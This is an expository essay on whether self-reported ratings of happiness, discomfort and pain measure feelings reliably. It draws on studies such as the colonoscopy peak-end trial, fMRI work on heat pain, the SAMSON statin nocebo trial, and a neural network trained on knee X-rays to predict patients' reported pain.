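These transformations need not be extreme. In the example, the tie comes when happiness is less skewed than income in the United States. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known findings about happiness. Among 59 countries, Nigeria ranked first when they stretched the happy end of the scale and last when they stretched the unhappy end, and the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.19. Economists had concluded that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. To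 get a statistically significant increase instead, Bond and Lang had to assume that happiness was more skewed than American incomes. Wherever the data allowed, they also tested the assumption that groups reported their happiness in the same way, and they rejected it every time.

One reply is to compare medians instead of means. Stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so medians keep their order. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) develops this approach, and *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that many published estimates of the mean can be read as medians, so a good deal of happiness research still holds. Medians suit harm less well. The median reader of comment B is not upset at all, and the median stays the same however badly the other four readers take the comment.

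Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tried a more practical test in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. They reasoned that if the numbers people give are meaningless, they shouldn't predict what people do. Using about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades, they checked whether satisfaction in one year predicted who would leave a home, a partner or a job, or go into hospital, by the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. The margins were often thin. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the other facts 8.9%. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction. The pattern held when they compared each person's answers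 across years, which removes the effect of any fixed habit of giving high or low numbers.

From this they concluded that people behave as though they can sense a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen and colleagues call that conclusion "unwarranted". The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would probably predict arthritis and heart disease, because the band's fans are getting old, but it doesn't measure health. The objection is fair for prediction in general but weaker here, because disliking a job is an obvious reason to leave it, whereas buying records doesn't cause arthritis.

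The steady fall in quitting is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each step up the rating scale goes with an equal drop in the chance of quitting, but the steps are equal in feeling only if that chance falls evenly as people feel better. Kaiser and Oswald also mostly followed individuals over time, while Bond and Lang were concerned with the average happiness of groups. An employer could use ratings to tell that Maria is likelier to quit than she was last year, but that wouldn't show that Germans are happier than Australians.

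*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close ratings come to having equal steps, instead of whether the steps are exactly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026). They asked people in Britain and the United States to arrange the numbers 0 to 10 along a line, with gaps that matched how they had used the numbers when rating their lives. The score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value, so equal gaps score 0 and a scale with its whole length in one gap scores 1. The average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the checks.

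They then re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on well-being. They could reverse about 60% of the results if they allowed any rescaling that kept the answers in order, and about 25% if they allowed only rescalings about as uneven as people's actual use of the scale. Precise estimates were much harder to reverse, but even mild rescaling could greatly change the ratios between effects, such as the harm from unemployment relative to that from losing income.

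By this measure, the ranking of comments A and B is fragile. It reverses if the step from "somewhat" to "very" is more than 1.5 times the step before it, a ratio that scores 0.2. That is only slightly more uneven than the average Kaiser and Lepinteur found, although they studied a longer scale and a different question. If one comment upset nine out of ten readers and another upset nobody, their ranking would be much less likely to reverse. Claiming that one comment is "twice as harmful" as another requires far better evidence than either ranking does.

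### Remembered and momentary discomfort

People's ratings of an experience while it is happening differ systematically from the ratings they give afterwards. This complicates the tests above, which assume that there is one feeling to report.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, which was often painful. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) report a trial with 682 patients, who rated their current pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the tube in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable, but less so than the earlier part of the procedure. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

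The extra minutes made the ending milder, with an average pain of 1.7 over the last three minutes, against 2.5 in the other group. Peak pain was about the same in both groups. Although the extra minutes added a little discomfort, patients who had them later rated the procedure's total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9), and fewer of them ranked it as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences (8.3% against 14.0%).

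Two invented patients show how this can happen. One reports pain of 4, 6, 8 and 7 in successive minutes, and the other reports the same scores followed by 3 and 1. The second patient's total is higher, at 29 against 25, but the average of the worst and last scores is lower, at 4.5 against 7.5. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with pleasant and unpleasant films in which a weighted average of the peak and the end predicted people's overall verdicts well. Tripling a film's length had no separate effect.

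In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain during the procedure, 0.44 with peak pain and 0.33 with pain at the end. Patients remembered roughly how bad the procedure had been, but they barely took into account how long it lasted, which had a correlation of only 0.10 with remembered discomfort.

That matters if, as Bentham held, a pain counts for its duration as well as its intensity. When Dana looks back on two months of insults, her discomfort rating may not be much higher than it would have been after two weeks, especially if the last few days were quiet. This is a guess, because half an hour in a clinic is very different from two months online. But if it is right, asking more people like Dana won't help, since their ratings will all tend to give duration too little weight.

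Later behaviour can't settle which rating is better either. The trial followed patients for a median of 5.3 years to see who came back for another colonoscopy. Among patients who remembered the original procedure as the worst experience on the list, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who remembered it as the least bad. The pain they had reported minute by minute did not significantly predict who returned. The remembered rating is therefore better by Kaiser and Oswald's test, even though the minute-by-minute ratings are a better record of what the patients went through.

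## How well do pain ratings measure pain?

The colonoscopy patients were rating something that nobody else could feel. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) likewise defines pain by what a person experiences. Under its definition, revised in 2020 for the first time since 1979, pain is an unpleasant "sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. Someone whose back hurts for no reason a doctor can find is therefore in pain if it feels like the pain of an injury.

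The notes to the definition distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to damaging or potentially damaging stimuli. A patient under general anaesthetic can have nociception without pain, because nerves still respond to the scalpel but the patient feels nothing. Another note says that a person's report of pain "should be respected". An earlier draft, reproduced in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), said a report should be "accepted as such and respected". Members of the public had pointed out that some people misrepresent pain for gain. Under the final wording, a doctor can respect a report without treating it as infallible.

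The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues warned the task force that the 1979 definition confused what pain is with how to tell that someone has it. That definition included experiences "described in terms of such damage", which critics said excluded babies and animals. Aydede (2019), in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, replied that the phrase came after an "or", so an experience could count as pain without being described. The new version drops the phrase and includes a note that speech is only one way of expressing pain. A rating is therefore evidence of pain, which can be good or bad.

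### Why doctors ask the patient

In 1968 the nurse Margo McCaffery wrote that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is". Aydede explains that the 1979 definition of pain was intended to protect people with chronic pain and no identifiable cause, whom doctors tended to suspect of making it up. *Don't tell me, show me* (Jordan, Martens and Birnie, 2021) describes how Isabel Jordan developed unexplained pain as a teenage athlete in the late 1980s and got less support the longer she went without a diagnosis.

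Self-report became the standard partly for this moral reason, which doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. A rule about respecting reports also doesn't help people who can't speak. Jordan and colleagues recall Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby whose doctors operated on his heart in the 1980s after giving him drugs that paralysed him but no anaesthetic. His mother's campaign helped to found the study of pain in children.

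On a numeric rating scale, patients give their doctor a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On a visual analogue scale, they mark a point on a line that has a description at each end. Other scales use words such as "mild" and "severe", or a row of faces for children. *Measuring pain and nociception* warns that pain scores, like happiness ratings, show only which pain is worse, not by how much. By contrast, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, cite earlier research to argue that marks on a visual analogue scale do show proportions, so an 8 means twice as much pain as a 4.

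### The same heat, from 0.07 to 10

Hoeppli and colleagues tested 101 healthy teenagers and adults in two sessions. In the first, participants rated 32 short pulses of heat on the forearm, from 35 to 49 °C. In the second, about five weeks later on average, they lay in a brain scanner while a small heated plate on the calf delivered ten-second pulses, most at 48 °C and a few at 47 °C. After each pulse they marked a line from "no pain sensation" (scored 0) to "most intense pain sensation imaginable" (scored 10).

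Participants' ratings of the 48 °C heat averaged 3.92 but ranged from 0.07, practically no pain, to 10, the worst pain they could imagine.

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which reflect brain activity. It could detect the effect of a one-degree difference, since people's brain responses and pain ratings were both higher at 48 °C than at 47 °C. But people who reported more pain at 48 °C did not have stronger brain responses than people who reported less. The researchers looked for a link in each brain region and found none. They also measured the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity that earlier research had linked to physical pain. All 101 people showed the pattern, but its strength had a correlation of just 0.002 with their ratings. A model trained on the study's own scans reached a correlation of 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

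Painful cold gave the same result, but sound did not. People who rated a 90-decibel tone as louder had more activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. The method could therefore detect differences between people, at least for sound.

Hoeppli and colleagues conclude that people really feel different amounts of pain from the same heat, and that brain scans don't detect the difference. The alternative explanation is that people feel about the same amount of pain but use the rating scale differently, in which case there would be no difference in pain for the scans to detect.

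They offer two main arguments against the rival explanation. First, participants with low, moderate and high sensitivity did not differ as groups in anxiety, depression or other traits that might bias a rating. Second, the groups did differ in how well their ratings distinguished temperatures. The least sensitive people needed a larger rise above 43 °C before they reported more pain. The most sensitive needed a larger drop from 49 °C before they rated the heat as less unpleasant, although not before they rated it as less intense.

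The argument from temperatures is the better one, because someone who adds two points to every rating would still rate 44 °C above 43 °C. But it relies on the same ratings that are in question. The researchers counted a temperature as distinguishable from 43 °C when a person gave it a higher rating half the time. Suppose Ana and Ben feel the same sensation at each temperature, but Ben gives a zero to anything short of serious pain. At 43, 44 and 45 °C, Ana answers 1, 2 and 3, while Ben answers 0, 0 and 1. Ben appears to need a bigger rise to feel a difference, though he noticed every step. A fairer test would have people feel two heat pulses and say which hurt more, without rating either.

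There is also direct evidence that people use the scale differently. *Assessing how individuals conceptualize numeric pain ratings* (Wiederien, Wang and Frey-Law, 2024) studies a questionnaire in which people say what number they would give to a mild, moderate or severe headache, toothache or burn. In earlier research using the questionnaire, one group's answers averaged about 1.5 for mild pain and 5.5 for severe pain, while another's averaged about 2.5 and 7.5. When 182 people with chronic pain answered a short version twice, a week apart, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.76, so these habits are fairly stable.

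Two points is a large difference for the same word, but it is much smaller than the difference between 0.07 and 10. Individuals will differ by more than group averages do, and they may also disagree about what counts as severe. Even so, scale use probably explains only part of the range. The loudness ratings support this, because people presumably have their own habits with that scale too, yet those ratings still matched brain activity.

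Gim, Lee and colleagues (2024) dispute the brain result in a published reply, *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI*. They argue that scans can explain differences between people, and that social and psychological factors can too. If they are right about psychology, the argument from anxiety and depression is much weaker. Better scans alone would not settle the matter, because researchers have to check any brain measure of pain against what people report. An earlier IASP task force, cited by Raja and colleagues, similarly concluded that brain imaging can't replace a person's own account.

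### What moves a rating

Even one person's ratings of the same heat vary. This worries people who run drug trials, because patients who report pain erratically tend to respond more to placebos, which makes it harder to show that a drug works. The Focused Analgesia Selection Test is meant to identify these patients before a trial. Each person rates a series of heat pulses. The test then fits a curve to the ratings and calculates how much of their variation the temperature explains, with a score of 1 for a perfectly consistent person.

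In *Limitations in the Assessment of Pain Reporting Reliability*, Milde, Brinskelle and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 55 healthy people. Each person received seven heat pulses at each of seven temperatures from 43 to 50 °C. The median score was 0.65, which seems to leave a lot of random error.

Some of the apparent error reflected differences in sensitivity to heat. About a third of the pulses were below the pain threshold of the person who received them. People scored about 5 percentage points lower for every 2.9 °C increase in their threshold, though the estimate is imprecise. Milde and colleagues think this is because people with higher thresholds gave many ratings at or near zero, which the curve fits badly. A drug trial that used the test to exclude unreliable reporters might therefore exclude people who are only less sensitive to heat.

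The procedure also lowered the scores. To stop the skin getting used to the heat, the experimenters moved the heating plate after every 14 pulses. On a 100-point scale, ratings were about 33 points higher for the first pulse on fresh skin and about 19 points higher for the second. Fresh skin may really have hurt more, in which case people scored lower for reporting a change correctly. Excluding these early ratings, which made up eight of the 49, raised the median score to 0.81. Milde and colleagues found this pattern by exploring the data, so it needs confirming, but it shows how easily a real change in pain can look like noise.

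Outside the laboratory, ratings can change with the setting. In *Variability in Self-Reported Preoperative Pain Between Clinic Visits and Day of Surgery*, Komatsu, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 1,027 patients about to have a knee or hip replaced or spinal bones fused. Each had rated their pain from 0 to 10 at a clinic visit and again on the day of surgery, before taking any painkillers. The clinic score was higher by a median of 3 points, and the most common score on the day of surgery was 0. The drop was about the same whether the clinic visit was a few days or nearly three months before surgery.

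Both ratings came before the operation, so it can't explain the drop. A knee may hurt less after a morning in bed than after a walk from the car park. Patients may also have felt better because they expected relief soon, or answered differently because a different person asked. Komatsu and colleagues cite a study in which about 80% of foot and ankle patients reported more pain to the surgeon than to the nurse, by an average of 2.9 points. It isn't possible to tell from Komatsu and colleagues' own records which score was right.

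They also asked patients awaiting thyroid or kidney operations, who had little reason to be in pain, and most answered 0 both times. So the clinic probably doesn't raise everyone's score. The day of surgery could still lower scores, but these patients couldn't show it because a score of 0 can't go any lower.

Researchers rarely report clearly when patients rated their pain before an operation. Komatsu and colleagues reviewed recent studies and found this information in only one of 24 on knee replacement, one of 20 on hip replacement, and none of 25 on spinal fusion.

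A patient's attitude to pain also affects the rating. *Objective Pain Assessment* (Xu and Huang, 2020) reports that many people with chronic pain magnify its severity, which psychologists call catastrophizing, while others understate their pain because they are ashamed or afraid of seeming weak. A catastrophizer's high rating may still be accurate, because pain is partly emotional by definition and dread can make a backache more unpleasant. Subtracting from the rating would make it more accurate only if the patient reported more pain than they felt, such as an 8 for pain that felt like a 5.

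Some patients have a reason to overstate their pain. Jordan and colleagues mention one who brought a seldom-needed wheelchair to the emergency department to be taken seriously. Reluctance to complain is harder to spot, because a stoical patient in pain and a comfortable patient can both report a 2.

### People who can't give a number

Some people with dementia can't rate their pain as a number or remember it long enough to report it. Carers can instead use a checklist of behaviours such as moaning, grimacing or rubbing a sore place. Smith and Harvey (2022), in *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, reviewed 51 studies of such methods, covering 5,924 people. The table gives the range of results for self-report and five of the observer methods. The first two columns of figures show reliability, and the third shows correlations with other measures that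 should be related to pain.

| Method | Same assessor, repeated | Different assessors | Correlation with related measures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.71–0.84 | 0.81–0.97 | 0.30–0.95 | Limited |
| Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia | 0.71–0.89 | 0.79–0.94 | 0.48–0.88 | Limited |
| Checklist of Nonverbal Pain Indicators | 0.23–0.65 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.46–0.88 | Moderate |
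| DOLOPLUS-2 | 0.71 | 0.35–0.86 | 0.33–0.70 | Moderate |
| MOBID | 0.79–0.92 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.51–0.54 | Moderate |
| Facial action coding | — | 0.94 | 0.12–0.46 | Moderate |

"Limited" in the last column means that the research is thin or weak, not that the method performed badly. Self-report was at least as reliable as most of the checklists, and far more reliable than the Checklist of Nonverbal Pain Indicators, which has a stronger evidence rating. But the self-report figures presumably come from people who could answer, and Smith and Harvey found too little evidence to compare mild dementia with severe. The figures give no reason to skip asking patients about their pain when they can answer, but they provide little information about patients who can't.

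Facial coding matters most for automated pain recognition because cameras are supposed to take over this work. Trained coders agree almost perfectly, but their codes correlate at only 0.12 to 0.46 with related measures. Those measures also contain errors, so the true relationship may be stronger. Even so, a camera system that copied the coders perfectly could be very consistent and still be a poor guide to pain. Someone who knows the patient might do better, for example by noticing that he has stopped humming, but none of the studies compared relatives with professionals.

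### One patient over time, or two patients

Suppose a woman rates her knee pain at 7 before starting a new drug and at 4 a week later. Whatever a 7 means to her, she probably used the scale in much the same way both times, so the fall is good evidence that her knee hurts less. *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed* combined experiments that varied heat and psychological influences such as expectations. Those factors explained 71% of the variation in each person's own ratings, but only 51% of the variation overall. Brain scans also seem more useful for following one person than for comparing people. AlphaGalileo's *Discovering the “Brain Fingerprints” of Chronic Pain* describes models, each built for one patient with fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain), that could track changes in that patient's pain over more than half a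 year.

But the woman should give both ratings in the same place, to the same person and at a similar moment. Komatsu and colleagues found that pain ratings fell by 3 points between the clinic visit and the day of surgery, before the operation.

If a woman rates her knee pain higher than her neighbour's 4, that is only weak evidence that he hurts less, because he may be someone who calls severe pain a 5. A 1 against a 9 is more convincing, since most people probably don't differ that much in how they use the scale. Comparing averages is safer when people are assigned to groups at random, as in a drug trial, because those with unusual rating habits should end up evenly spread. That doesn't work for comparing men with women or one country with another, since rating habits may differ between the groups.

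A developer training a camera system on patients' ratings has the same problem. Two patients may grimace in the same way while one rates the pain 4 and the other 7, and the system can't learn from their faces which rating is right. Its labels would be better if it learned to predict whether each patient's pain had gone up or down since that patient's last rating.

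## When do pain and injury come apart?

Damage and pain often don't occur together, so a developer can't reliably check a patient's pain rating of 7 by looking for damage in the patient's body. A worn joint on a scan doesn't prove that the rating is right, and the rating may be right even if the joint looks healthy.

### Damage that nobody feels

The discs between the bones of the spine dry out, flatten and bulge as people age. Doctors call these changes degeneration and often blame them for back pain, partly because most of the backs they scan are painful. In 2015 researchers pooled 33 studies that had scanned a total of 3,110 people without back pain. They estimated that 37% of pain-free 20-year-olds have disc degeneration, rising to 96% of pain-free 80-year-olds. *Rate of lumbar paravertebral muscle fat infiltration versus spinal degeneration* reprints their estimates of 52% at age 30,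 68% at 40 and 80% at 50. The estimated share of pain-free people with bulging discs rises from 30% at age 20 to 84% at 80.

A developer who labelled every degenerated disc as a source of pain would mislabel nearly all pain-free 80-year-olds. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn doctors in *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* not to equate degeneration on a scan with pain from the disc.

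The scans still carry some information about pain. Later in 2015, several of the same researchers combined 14 studies of 3,097 people aged 50 or under to compare those who had back pain with those who didn't (Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues, 2015, *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration*). In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a finding is more common in people with pain. If the interval beside the ratio includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

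| Finding on the scan | Without back pain | With back pain | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 34.4% | 57.4% | 2.24 (1.21–4.15) |
| Disc protrusion (part of the disc sticks out) | 19.1% | 42.2% | 2.65 (1.52–4.62) |
| Disc bulge | 5.9% | 43.2% | 7.54 (1.28–44.56) |
| Disc extrusion (the inside has pushed out further) | 1.8% | 7.1% | 4.38 (1.98–9.68) |
| Tear in the disc's outer ring | 11.3% | 20.1% | 1.79 (0.97–3.31) |

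By these figures, in a group of 100 people with back pain and 100 without, about 57 of those with pain and 34 of those without would have a degenerated disc. A doctor who inferred pain from degeneration would be right about 57 of those 91 people, or 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Disc extrusion is a more reliable sign of pain, but it is rare. About seven of the nine people who had it would be in pain, but a doctor relying on it would miss the other 93 people with back pain.

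The figures for bulges need more caution. They come from three studies with very different results, and the figure of 5.9% for pain-free people is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of 30% at age 20. Radiologists have not always defined bulges the same way, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Crude scoring can also hide a real link between damage and pain. *Back pain was less explained than leg pain* points out that an MRI scan can't distinguish old changes from new ones. Many studies also record only whether a change is present, so one worn disc counts as much as five. In one study, researchers used software to regrade the scans of about 1,400 women on a single scale. Severe degeneration was more common in the women with chronic back pain, at least in the lowest discs of those under 60.

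Better grading may not help much with young people. *The intervertebral disc during growth* reports disc changes in 38% of participants aged 18 or 19, with no link to reported back pain. A review of earlier studies found degeneration in 44% of children with back pain and 22% of those without. But those studies took place in hospitals, where the children with back pain may have had unusually severe symptoms.

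People may fail to notice a worn disc because it wears out over years, but fresh injuries can go unfelt too. *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005) reproduces the abstract of a 1982 study by Melzack, Wall and Ty, who questioned 138 patients at an emergency clinic. They left out anyone with life-threatening injuries and anyone who was drunk, agitated or in shock. Even so, 51 patients (37%) said they had felt no pain when they were hurt. Most of them began to feel pain within an hour, but a few felt none for nine hours or more.

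None of these patients expected to gain anything from their injury, and most were embarrassed at having seemed careless or worried about losing wages. Their reported lack of pain therefore probably didn't come from expecting a benefit, as it might for a soldier whose wound gets him sent home. They described the injury afterwards, though, so some may have forgotten a brief pain at the start.

Most injured people are in pain by the time they reach a hospital. *Pain prevalence and pain relief in trauma patients* (2008) found pain in 91% of 450 patients on admission. This is compatible with the earlier result if many of the patients who felt nothing at first began to hurt on the way. In that case, a pain rating collected at the scene of an accident would miss more injuries than one collected an hour later.

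People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare inherited conditions, don't feel pain from a burn or a broken bone, though many can feel an ordinary touch. Young children with such a condition bite their tongues and lips badly, and adults can ruin a joint by walking on a fracture they don't know about. If a child with this condition rates the pain of a scald at 0, the rating is accurate, but it would be dangerous to use it as a label for injury.

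### Pain with no damage to match

Pain can also occur when doctors can find no damage, or continue after an injury has healed. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* (Reneman, Selb and colleagues, 2022) gives fibromyalgia and chronic migraine as examples of chronic primary pain. *The usage of a modified straight-leg raise neurodynamic test and hamstring flexibility* (Hermosura, Lohman and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of chronic primary pain as pain that persists or recurs for more than three months, causes significant distress or disability, and is not better explained by another diagnosis.

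Hermosura and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of people with chronic back pain have "non-specific" pain, meaning that nobody has identified an anatomical cause. Some of these patients may still have damage that current scans don't show.

A definition of pain that requires damage can exclude people with chronic primary pain from care. Reneman and colleagues found that a World Health Organization classification described pain as a feeling that indicates potential or actual damage to the body. The organization's catalogue of treatments used the same wording. Read strictly, that wording would leave these patients out of the treatments listed for pain, so Reneman and colleagues proposed replacing it with the IASP definition.

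If such patients exaggerate their pain, as doctors have tended to suspect, their scores may be unusually high. Xu, Morris and Piel (2021) compared pain scores from American emergency departments in *The Utility of Pain Scale to Assess Verifiable vs Non-Verifiable Pain*. These departments collect scores from nearly everyone, partly because health authorities made pain control a measure of quality. The survey data represented about 55 million adult visits in 2015. The study called a condition verifiable if the final diagnosis was an injury, a heart attack, a kidney stone or a blocked intestine. Patients with those diagnoses rated their pain 6.27 out of 10 on average, and patients with other painful complaints rated theirs 6.56.

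This evidence is too weak to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that emergency pain scores probably reflect psychology more than physiology. After they adjusted for patients' age, sex and other characteristics, the gap was 0.185 points. After they also adjusted for chronic illnesses such as diabetes and depression, it was 0.155 points and no longer statistically significant.

The grouping is also rough. Appendicitis is not on the list of verifiable diagnoses, so a badly inflamed appendix would count as non-verifiable pain. Nearly half of the verifiable cases were superficial soft-tissue injuries. Someone with a cut may come in for stitches even if it barely hurts, but someone with an unexplained stomach ache will probably stay home unless it is severe. That difference could produce the whole gap without anyone exaggerating.

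Within the verifiable group, kidney stones had the highest average pain score, at 7.59, and head injuries had the lowest, at 4.77. But a kidney stone can be agonising and leave no lasting damage, while a head injury can kill someone who reports little pain. A triage nurse who ranked patients by pain alone would often see less urgent patients first.

### Side effects without the drug

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking them later stop, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. But in trials with more than 80,000 participants who didn't know which tablets they were taking, people on a placebo (a tablet with no active drug) reported as many symptoms as people on a statin.

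Howard, Wood and colleagues ran the SAMSON trial to explain this contradiction (*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, 2021). They recruited 60 people in Britain who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year. Four held a statin, four held identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which tablets were which.

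Participants used a phone app to rate their symptoms each day from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. The main analysis then used statistical estimates of what their scores would have been on the remaining days if they had continued. Otherwise, the people who reacted worst would have had better scores after stopping, which would have made the tablets look milder than they were.

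Forty-nine people completed the year. The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Howard and colleagues wanted to know how much of the increase on statins also occurred on placebo, which they called the nocebo ratio:

$$\text{nocebo ratio} = \frac{\text{placebo} - \text{no tablet}}{\text{statin} - \text{no tablet}} = \frac{15.4 - 8.0}{16.3 - 8.0} = \frac{7.4}{8.3} \approx 0.89$$

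The published figure is 0.90, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding. So about nine-tenths of the extra symptoms appeared when people took tablets with no statin.

Howard and colleagues originally planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average the results. That failed because some people felt about the same on statins as on no tablets, or slightly better, which made the denominator tiny or negative. Suppose Carol scores 10 without tablets, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on statins. Her ratio is 4/0.5, or 8. If her statin score were 9.5 instead, just one point lower on a 100-point scale, her ratio would be 4/−0.5, or −8.

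The planned calculation gave an average of 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. An independent statistician advised the researchers to average the scores first and then calculate one ratio for the whole group. They changed the method after some participants had finished the trial, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but they published both results and the reason for the change was arithmetical. The pooled ratio still describes only the group's average. It doesn't mean that nine in ten people had a nocebo effect, or that nine-tenths of Carol's symptoms were nocebo.

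The trial also does not rule out a modest effect of the drug itself. Participants stopped early in 46 of 213 statin months and 38 of 221 placebo months. The odds of stopping were 1.48 times as high on statins, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.62, so the true difference could be zero or substantial. The trial tested one statin at one dose, only in people whose symptoms had come on quickly, and was far too small to detect rare injuries. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) cites an analysis of 30 trials with 83,858 patients, in which seven people on statins and five people not taking them had severe muscle breakdown.

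The participants were sure that statins had made them ill, and by everyday standards they had good evidence, since they felt worse when they took the tablets and better when they stopped. In the trial, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped a statin. But the same happened on 60% of the occasions when they stopped a placebo, so quick relief doesn't show that the drug caused the symptoms.

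People also tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it once they have recovered, so aches that come and go by themselves will seem to be caused by the tablets. SAMSON prevented this by randomizing when participants took tablets, and some participants' charts showed that tablets had little to do with their symptoms. Participant 10 had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Participant 53 had almost none, despite having given up statins as intolerable. Participant 45 felt worse on tablets, but equally so on statin and placebo.

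Howard, Wood and Francis insist that nocebo symptoms are as real as the sweating and palpitations of someone facing an armed robber. The scores alone can't fully establish this, because participants knew when a bottle was empty and may have paid less attention in those months to minor aches they would otherwise have recorded. But people also stopped taking placebo tablets because they felt so ill, which suggests that more changed than how they filled in an app.

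Without the empty bottles, the trial couldn't have distinguished nocebo symptoms from ordinary aches. StatinWISE, a similar British trial with 200 patients, compared only statin and placebo periods. It also found no significant difference, but it didn't measure how people felt when they took nothing.

The participants' reports from before the trial were thus mostly right that they felt ill, but the drug was mostly not the cause. If a developer had used those reports to train a model to label statins as harmful, the model might have predicted quite well who would feel ill after starting tablets. But it would have given bad advice, because switching such a patient to another tablet could bring on the same symptoms. Seeing their own results helped many participants more. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped tablets early during the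 trial because of side effects.

### When the expert measure was at fault

In SAMSON, a careful experiment corrected the patients. Research on arthritic knees shows that patients' reports can also correct the experts.

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients. Radiologists grade arthritis on an X-ray from 0 to 4, using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients have somewhat worse grades on average, but when researchers compare people with the same grade, most of the gap in pain remains. This seemed to suggest that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress, but it could also have come from damage inside the knee that the grades didn't capture.

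In 2021 American researchers tested this second possibility by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain reports from their X-rays. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each observation paired an X-ray with a pain score from 0 (most pain) to 100 (least pain), based on a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295.

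They then measured the gap with a simple equation:

$$\text{pain score} = a + b \times \text{severity} + c \times \text{group}$$

"Group" is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for anyone else, and "severity" is either the radiologist's grade or the network's prediction. $c$ is the difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure. If adding severity to the equation shrinks $c$, the measure accounts for part of the gap. The researchers did the same for patients with lower incomes and those without a college degree.

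| Gap in pain score between | No severity measure | After radiologists' grade | After the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (accounts for 9%) | 6.1 (accounts for 43%) |
| Lower and higher incomes | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The percentages come from unrounded scores. For the racial gap, the confidence intervals are 3% to 16% for the radiologists' grades and 33% to 56% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

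The network still did much better than the five-step grade when the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grade groups, so its finer scores don't fully explain its advantage. The signs that radiologists already record explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions, so it wasn't just combining them. When the researchers trained it at four of the study's five sites and tested it at the fifth, it accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, against 7% for the grades.

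A more serious worry is that the network had learned to recognise Black patients' X-rays and predict more pain for them. That would shrink $c$ without revealing any damage. The researchers found that the network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it did so better than the radiologists' grades within each group. This shows that the network had learned something about knees, but it doesn't rule out that the score also depended partly on recognising race.

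Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could hardly have learned to associate signs of race with more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients. Some of that difference may come from types of damage that are more common in Black patients and some from recognising race, but the experiment can't separate the two.

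The network predicted individual patients' knee pain poorly, so a doctor shouldn't use its score to decide that a patient is exaggerating. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. It could still account for much of the gap between groups, because many things that make one person report more pain than another, including how they use a rating scale, may average out across hundreds of people.

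As a check on their method, the researchers also trained a network to reproduce the radiologists' grades, and it explained 87% of the variation in them. It matched its labels far better than the network trained on pain matched its own, but the grades it had learned to copy accounted for only 9% of the racial gap. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022) warn, in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, that when developers train models on clinical scores that underestimate how ill Black patients are, they automate the neglect of those patients' pain. High accuracy against such scores would make the neglect harder to notice.

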